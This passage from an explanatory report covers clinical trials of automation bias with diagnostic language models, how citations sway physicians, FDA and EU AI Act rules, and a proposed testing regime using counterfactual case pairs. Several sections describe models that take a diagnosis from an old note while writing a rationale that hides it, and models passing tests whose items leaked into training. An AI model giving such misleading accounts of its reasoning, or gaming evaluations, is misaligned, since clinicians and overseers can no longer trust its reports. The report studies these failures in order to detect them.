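In earlier experiments with imaging systems, wrong advice misled clinicians. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that explanations did not protect clinicians from the advice of a deliberately biased imaging model. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment, in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced radiologists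 fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Later trials found the same problem with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in the advice on three of the cases.

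Physicians who received only correct advice scored 84.9%, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. These scores are averages over all six cases, so if the flawed advice did no harm on the three cases without errors, the loss on the affected cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the advice was probably larger.

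A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce the harm. Seventy-two physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on how three other language models rated the advice. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

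The traffic light may be worse at catching errors caused by shortcuts. The researchers had inserted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the other models to agree with them. If several models learned the same shortcut from similar data, they would agree with each other's mistakes and the light would be green.

A doctor may also find a shortcut harder to spot than an inserted error. As the hint tests showed, a model that takes its diagnosis from an old note can still write an explanation that cites only real findings. If that diagnosis is correct, the doctor has no error to notice.

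### Citations can make wrong advice more convincing

Many clinical products now show sources with their answers so doctors can check the answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied such an assistant in dermatology. It paired answers from Llama 4 Scout, an open model, with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions, saw the assistant's answers and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answers, and could then change their own.

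Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Out of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Chanda and colleagues then looked at the cases where the physician and the assistant had disagreed and one of them was right:

| Situation | A source seemed to support the assistant | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right, physician wrong: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
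| Assistant wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians nearly always rejected the assistant's bad advice when the sources did not seem to support it, and usually accepted it when they did. The sources therefore helped physicians reject unsupported errors, but made errors they seemed to support more convincing.

This doesn't prove that the citations caused the physicians to give up their answers. The physicians judged the support themselves, and those already persuaded by the assistant may have read the sources more generously. The wrong answers with apparent support may also have come from harder questions. A trial that randomly showed or hid the sources would settle this. The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, but a 57-point difference is too large to plausibly be chance.

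Even when a source really does support the answer, it doesn't reveal what determined it.

### What readers can judge from an explanation

Afolabi and colleagues, who ran the redaction and hint tests described earlier, also had five physicians and ten laypeople rate answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The raters scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written which.

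| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

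The physicians found the three models almost equally logical but not equally accurate. How logical an answer seems is therefore a poor guide to whether its diagnosis is right.

Afolabi and colleagues report that laypeople hardly distinguished between the models, which is roughly true for trust, at least between ChatGPT (3.98) and Claude (3.91), but not for actionability. Laypeople's actionability ratings differed by 0.71 points between the best and worst models, more than the 0.54 points between the physicians' accuracy ratings. Raters in both groups agreed only moderately with one another, at about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Claude's low score for completeness may partly reflect the limit of 300 tokens (word fragments) that the researchers set for its answers.

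The physicians' ratings measure the medical quality of the text, although the paper describes them as a measure of faithfulness. Faithfulness, as defined earlier, depends on what determined the answer, which a reader can't see.

### Physicians with and without a model

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known randomised trial of whether a language model helps doctors diagnose. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The scoring covered their list of possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against them, and their proposed next steps.

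The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30). *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls the result sobering for supporters of collaboration between people and AI.

The physicians may have ignored good advice. The scoring may also favour the model, which can write out the evidence for and against every disease in seconds, while a doctor with ten minutes per case may leave out points that seem obvious. Either way, the trial shows that a model's score when it works alone doesn't predict how well doctors will do with it.

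In Chanda's study, by contrast, doctors improved by almost 12 points. They had to look at the assistant's answer to every question, while the doctors in Goh's study could decide when and how to use the model. Chanda and colleagues also compared the same doctors before and after they saw the assistant's answers, so a second look at the question may explain part of the gain.

Most of these trials used written cases, in which somebody has already gathered the findings. A 2026 trial, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, came closer to practice by testing a system that made suggestions by voice while the doctor was still questioning a simulated patient. The researchers report signs of overreliance here too. Advice given then can influence which questions the doctor asks next, so a bad suggestion could keep the doctor from finding the swollen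 calf.

Brodeur and colleagues call for trials in actual patient care. Such trials are needed to find out whether patients do better, which written cases cannot show, but their results will not establish whether the model reasons well.

### What patient outcomes leave unknown

A hospital trial measures the doctor and the model together. Outcomes may be good because the doctor caught the model's mistakes, or disappointing because the doctor ignored its good advice, as may have happened in Goh's trial.

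Outcomes are also averages, and a shortcut can improve an average. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive with breathlessness and pleuritic pain, and 20 of them have an embolism that doctors did not suspect because the presentation is unusual. One model relies on whether a doctor has already ordered a scan for clots. It gets 95% of the 980 ordinary patients right but only 10% of the 20 unusual ones. Another model relies on the patient's findings and gets 93% and 80% right:

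| Model | Ordinary patients right | Unusual patients right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the scan order | 931 of 980 | 2 of 20 | 933 of 1,000 |
| Relies on the findings | 911 of 980 | 16 of 20 | 927 of 1,000 |

The first model would score slightly higher in a trial that counted correct diagnoses, although it misses nearly all the patients who most need help. As with the chest tubes in medical imaging, repeating the trial at another hospital might not expose the shortcut.

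Reporting results for unusual patients separately helps, but a trial seldom has enough of them. If a trial included 20 and the model diagnosed them all correctly, its true error rate in such patients could still be as high as 14%, because a model with that error rate would get all 20 right about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Lowering that limit to 1% would require about 300 such patients with no errors.

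Doctors may also be least able to correct the model when the disease is rare. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that models' suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of that benefit, and adding the model's chain of thought did not restore it.

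## Deciding what evidence to require before using a model for diagnosis

No trial of realistic size will include hundreds of patients with an unusual form of each dangerous disease. Hospitals therefore have to accept or reject a model on incomplete evidence, and people disagree about what should make up for what is missing.

### Outcomes or mechanism

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Doctors trust these drugs because they work. On this view, a hospital should ask whether careful studies have confirmed a model's accuracy on the task it will do, and shouldn't reject an accurate one because it is opaque.

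In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam recommended rigorous validation instead of relying on current explanations of model outputs. Basu and colleagues summarise their argument as being that these explanations offer "false hope" because they don't reliably indicate when a model is wrong.

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models simple enough to read, such as a short point score, rather than opaque models with explanations added afterwards. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors can't evaluate a model rigorously if they can only send prompts and read answers. Auditors who also have access to the model's internals and information about its training can search for failures more efficiently and may find a cue that nobody had thought to edit.

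Ghassemi and Rudin draw opposite conclusions, but both distrust explanations generated after the fact. Neither would accept well-written explanations as a reason to buy a language model.

The comparison with drugs works best when the next patient resembles those in the trial. Doctors can apply a drug trial's results to somewhat different patients because human bodies are much alike, but they have less reason to do so with a model. The model in the earlier example, which relies on scan orders, fails on patients whose embolism nobody suspected, because nobody ordered a scan for them.

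A hospital can validate the model again when its patient population changes, as supporters of outcome studies may recommend, but only if somebody notices the change. The model could also lose accuracy while the patients stay the same, for example if the hospital redesigns its referral form and drops the line for the referring clinic's diagnosis. The hospital could avoid this if it knew in advance that the model relied on that line.

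Both trials and studies of a model's internals go out of date when a new version replaces the one tested. Aspirin is the same molecule it was a century ago, but a provider may replace a model before a trial of it has finished. Researchers who find a feature inside one version have to find it again in the next.

Edited cases can help resolve much of this dispute. Like an outcome study, they measure behaviour, but they can cover patients a trial would hardly ever include, and an evaluator can rerun them on a new version of the model within a day. However, they test only the cues that somebody chose to edit. A doctor who makes the decision may catch some of the errors these tests miss. Casper's argument for access is strongest when nobody reviews the output, because those errors would then go uncaught.

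### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding FDA guidance issued in January, explains how the agency interprets the law's four conditions for exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from medical information such as symptoms and test results. It must support a health professional rather than a patient. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

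A model that reads the embolism case as text, including the radiologist's report, might meet all four criteria. The FDA's examples include software that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. Such software may offer a single diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes allowing single recommendations as one of the main changes since 2022.

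The same model would be a device if it read the radiograph itself or gave its advice to the patient. It would probably also be a device if an emergency department used it for suspected embolism, because the FDA considers professionals unlikely to have time to review the basis for a critical, time-sensitive decision. The FDA treats software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device.

### Whether a written rationale passes the FDA's test

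If a model diagnoses pneumonia because an old note says "pneumonia", but its response cites only the patient's cough and temperature, the doctor can't use that response to review the basis for the diagnosis.

On one view, a doctor can judge a model's answer by comparing the cited findings with the chart and the guidelines. It then doesn't matter how the model reached the answer, just as it doesn't matter how a textbook's author came to believe a claim that the reader can check.

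But the FDA also wants the user to understand how the software applied its logic to the particular patient. One of its examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails the test partly because the doctor can't learn "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". In the pneumonia case, the old note is such a variable, and the response gives reasons for the diagnosis without mentioning it.

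The second reading fits the purpose of the condition better, because a doctor can't discount an answer that repeats the old note without knowing that it does. Software that meets all four conditions avoids FDA review, so if a fluent rationale were enough to meet this condition, a model could avoid review with text that hides what determined its answers.

The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether they meet this condition. In a suitable test, developers would plant a wrong diagnosis in the record, show doctors the model's responses that adopted it, and count how many doctors trace the answer back to the planted diagnosis.

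### European duties and their dates

Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, usually counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Providers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep records and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" (quoted by Basu and colleagues). Hospitals that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them and must monitor how they work. The Act doesn't set a maximum flip rate or any other numerical threshold for diagnostic models.

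None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its author updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
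| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Triage software belongs in the first row if it isn't certified as a medical device, according to MedDeviceGuide's *EU AI Act Omnibus Amendment 2026 Medical Device Impact Guide*. The second date may never matter much for devices, because the European Commission has proposed a revision of device law that would stop the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to them, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Existing device law applies in the meantime. The detailed technical standards are also late, with only one, on quality management, published by October 2026.

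A hospital that buys a model now can't assume that the AI Act required anyone to test it, but it can write the tests it wants into the contract.

### What reporting guidelines add

TRIPOD-LLM (2025) lists what researchers should report when they develop or evaluate a language model for health care, including the model version and the prompts they used. DECIDE-AI (2022) does the same for the first small studies of AI decision support in live care, where it matters how clinicians use the advice. Both are useful lists of questions for a vendor, but neither sets a minimum standard that a model must meet.

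Following a reporting guideline doesn't guarantee that a study ran the right control. Basu and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI, a related guideline for prediction models, but did not report how well their probe worked within each source of text, which was the most important check on its result.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose that, on edited cases, a model keeps the old diagnosis at a true rate (its bias trap rate) of *p*. The chance that it gets through *n* independent pairs without a single such failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

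(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

If a model fails on none of *n* pairs, the upper limit on its trap rate is about 3/*n*, so ruling out a trap rate above 1% takes about 300 pairs with no failures.

Requiring a perfect score has a drawback. A very good model, with a true rate of 0.1%, has only a 74% chance of getting through 300 pairs without a failure, so the hospital would reject it about a quarter of the time. Allowing one or two failures in a larger set gives the same protection against bad models and treats good ones more fairly:

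| Failures allowed | Pairs needed to rule out a rate above 1% | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.1% passes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 74 |
| 1 | 475 | 92 |
| 2 | 630 | 97 |

The hospital must choose a row before it sees any results. If it starts with 300 pairs and adds more whenever the model fails, a bad model gets several chances to pass.

A pair counts towards these totals only if the model diagnosed the original version correctly. If the model gets 80% of the originals right, testers need 375 pairs to get 300 usable ones.

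The pairs must also be independent. Suppose an evaluator writes 30 pairs and has a language model reword each of them ten ways. If results within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 pairs carry about as much information as

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

independent ones, and the upper limit is 5.5% instead of 1%.

The failure rate for a single disease can also be much higher than the overall rate. If a disease makes up a share *w* of the pairs and the overall failure rate is *R*, the disease's failure rate can be as high as *R*/*w*. With an overall rate of 2%, a disease that accounts for 5% of the pairs could have a failure rate of 40%. If it accounts for 1%, the model could fail on every one of its pairs.

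Testing the same number of pairs for each disease helps only if that number is large enough. Three hundred pairs spread over 30 diseases give ten each, and ten pairs with no failures are still compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, ruling out a rate above 10% takes about 30 pairs per disease with no failures, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300.

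### A proposal graded by use

The requirements below are a reasoned proposal, and no regulator has adopted them. They depend mainly on how likely someone is to notice a wrong answer before it harms a patient.

| Use | Tests | Who runs them | What should stop adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference lookup: a clinician asks a general question | Newly written questions without options; swapped drug names; a check that each cited passage supports the answer | The developer, with the hospital repeating the citation check on 60 of its own questions | Any unsupported answer among the 60 |
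| Second opinion: a doctor makes the diagnosis | Invariance tests with a noise baseline; counterfactual pairs for diseases that are dangerous to confuse; wrong diagnoses planted in the notes; doctors with and without the model | An independent tester for the pairs; the hospital for the rest | A bias trap rate above that of clinicians on the same pairs; more than 5 points of excess flips; doctors no more accurate with the model than without it |
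| Triage without review: the model decides how soon somebody sees the patient | All the tests for a second opinion, with at least 300 pairs for each emergency; a trial run on real patients with the output hidden from staff; an audit of reasoning traces and internals | An independent tester, with the provider's cooperation | An upper limit above 1% for any emergency; a planted diagnosis that makes the model rate an emergency as less urgent; no access for the auditor |

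The thresholds are judgements. If none of sixty answers is unsupported, the upper limit for the rate of unsupported answers is 5%, which seems tolerable when a clinician reads the source and applies it. For triage, each pair should match an emergency with a mild condition that resembles it, such as an embolism with a strained chest muscle. A trap rate of 1% could then mean ten missed emergencies in every thousand that look mild at first, and some hospitals will find that too many.

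For a model used as a second opinion, the best standard is the clinicians' own trap rate, which evaluators can measure when they validate the pairs. Current models often don't disclose when an old note influenced their answer, so a rule against any undisclosed influence would probably exclude them all. A hospital can instead remove other people's unconfirmed diagnoses from the text before the model reads it. The hospital should keep confirmed history, because an earlier clot is evidence for a new one.

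The purpose of auditing a model's internals here is to suggest new tests. If the auditor finds a feature that responds to "scan ordered" and influences the triage level, the evaluator can write pairs of cases that differ only in whether a scan was ordered. The audit can't certify the model as safe, because present methods explain only some answers and correct only a minority of errors.

Few hospitals could carry out the tests for unreviewed triage on their own, so somebody has to do them once for many hospitals. Testing 20 emergencies with 300 pairs each requires 12,000 case versions. If three clinicians diagnose every version and take five minutes each time, the validation takes 3,000 clinician hours.

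Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible, and have told the FDA that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Developers have the money and the access, but if they hold the test pairs, they can also train on them. It would be safer for developers to pay for the testing and for an independent body to keep the pairs secret.

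### How the proposal compares with published frameworks

The closest official counterpart to the table above is the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026 that is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA would rate each function on two scales: how independently it acts, from giving information to acting with no supervision, and how much harm a wrong output could do. The table grades only by use, so it can miss differences in harm. Looking up the dose of a clot-dissolving drug can be riskier than triaging a rash, so a hospital should apply the next row's tests whenever a wrong answer could kill quickly.

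The FDA also describes ten kinds of benchmark test. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, one covers repeated runs, paraphrases and input order, which are all invariance tests. Another covers premature closure, in which a model settles on a diagnosis too early. The consultancy's list does not include counterfactual pairs or any test of whether a model's explanation matches what determined its answer.

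After benchmarking, the FDA would want confirmation in realistic use, with evidence ranging from past patients' data to prospective studies. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA leaves the sample sizes open. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA also asks whether independent organisations could hold secret test data and run some of the tests. The 3,000 hours above are one argument for this arrangement.

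Academic rubrics mostly grade the text of a model's reasoning. Jiang and colleagues reviewed these rubrics and found that none covers all of clinical reasoning and that faithfulness is the weakest area. They recommend safety caps that success elsewhere cannot offset, and the last column of the table follows the same principle. They also describe a study by Ismail and colleagues that shows why such caps are needed. On five difficult cases, models met 80 to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32 to 42% of the criteria essential for safety.

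Rubrics are also slow to apply by hand, so evaluators often use another language model as the judge. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, compared such judges with medical experts on 500 questions. When the judge was given reasoning paths written by experts, its ranking of 12 models closely matched the experts' ranking (a rank correlation of 0.88). Without those paths, the two rankings were almost unrelated (0.06), and the judge gave every model a high score. Judging with the paths cut the grading time from about 62 hours to under one, but experts had to write them first.

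Experts in that study gave MedGemma-27B the highest score for its reasoning. In MedEinst, the same model had a bias trap rate above 50%. The two studies used different questions, but a hospital shouldn't accept a high score for written reasoning in place of results on counterfactual pairs.

### A purchasing decision with invented figures

Suppose a vendor offers a hospital a diagnostic model. All the figures here are invented. An independent tester has run 500 counterfactual pairs, which clinicians had validated by diagnosing both versions blind, and some further tests:

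| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original cases | 470 of 500 (94%) |
| Answers changed after irrelevant edits | 45 of 500 (9%) |
| Answers changed when the tester repeated the original prompt | 30 of 500 (6%) |
| Old diagnosis kept after the findings changed | 85 of 470 (18%) |
| Wrong diagnosis planted in the notes and adopted | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Responses that mentioned the planted diagnosis, where the model adopted it | 6 of 60 (10%) |

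The vendor's brochure gives only the first line. The next two lines show 3 points of excess flips, which is below the proposed limit of 5. If different cases flipped in the two runs, the 95% confidence interval extends to 6.4 points, which is above the limit, so the hospital might ask for more test cases.

The bias trap rate is the main problem, with an interval of about 15 to 22%. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients first appear to have a common disease, but their other findings point to a different one. If the model errs on them as often as it did on the edited cases, it will misdiagnose nine of them with the common disease. Those nine errors lower its accuracy by less than one percentage point, so they would be hard to detect from an accuracy figure of 94%.

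The last two lines show that the doctor often won't see where an answer came from. When the model adopts a wrong diagnosis from the notes, nine out of ten responses don't mention that the diagnosis came from there.

These results don't rule out using the model for reference lookup, but they don't show that it is suitable either, because nobody has checked whether its sources support its answers. The hospital can check this with 60 questions of its own.

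The results don't yet support using the model for second opinions. The hospital first needs the clinicians' trap rate on the same pairs, which the tester can calculate from the blind diagnoses. If the clinicians' rate is 8%, the hospital should decline. If it is 25%, the model might help, depending on whether it fails on the same patients as the clinicians. If their errors are independent, both would be wrong on about 4.5% of such patients. If the same features mislead both, the figure could be as high as 18%, and the model would add little except false reassurance. The tester can count the cases that both got wrong.

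If the overlap is small, the next step is a trial with the hospital's doctors. They should record their own diagnosis before they see the model's, because people tend to defer to automated advice. The software should remove unconfirmed diagnoses from the notes.

Triage without review is out of the question. Even the lower end of the interval is about 15 times the proposed limit.

The vendor may point out that 40 of the 85 failures come from only five disease pairs and offer to switch the model off for those. This could work, but the hospital can't judge it from the same results, because removing the five worst groups after seeing the scores makes the rest look better partly by luck. The tester should run new pairs for the remaining diseases.

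### Testing again after an update

A test result applies to one version of the whole product. WSGR reports that the FDA is considering testing the device as users will receive it, because the prompts, reference material and user interface all affect how it performs. The product may therefore need new tests if any of these changes, even if the underlying model is the same.

A vendor may build its product on a model from another company, which has no contract with the hospital and may update the model without telling anyone. Innolitics recommends that vendors negotiate fixed versions and advance notice of updates, and it has proposed rerunning a test every night to detect unannounced changes.

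Such a check takes little effort, but it has to allow for noise. Suppose the hospital reruns 100 fixed cases each night and compares the answers with the approved version's. If 4% of answers change by chance, about four will differ on a night when the model hasn't changed. An alarm set to go off at 12 changed answers would give a false alarm less than once in two years. If an update changed 15% of the answers, the alarm would have about an 84% chance of going off on the first night. The hospital would then need to run the full set of tests, because the alarm doesn't show whether the new answers are better or worse.

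The hospital should compare individual pairs as well as totals in the full test results. Suppose the old and new versions each fail on 12 of 400 pairs. If they fail on the same 12, little has changed. If the new version fails on a different 12, doctors who had learned to distrust the model on certain diseases now face different errors. And if four of those new failures are missed embolisms, the hospital has good reason to keep the old version.

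Some of the pairs should be new each time. A provider may train on what its customers send it, and a later version of the model could then pass because the test was in its training data. If a model does much better on the old pairs than on new ones of equal difficulty, the old ones have probably leaked.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, strongly favours this, arguing that monitoring finds failures that no study before approval could predict. Lenz notes that the agency has raised the idea before but has been reluctant to act on it.

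Monitoring is good at detecting a drop in performance that affects many patients, but poor at detecting a shortcut that fails in rare ones. If a hospital sees five patients a year with an unusual embolism, it needs 30 cases without a miss, which takes six years, to rule out a failure rate above 10%. The model will have changed several times by then. The hospital may also never learn of a miss, because a patient sent home with an embolism may go to another hospital or die before anyone makes the diagnosis. Counterfactual pairs can test for the same failure before the model is used on patients.
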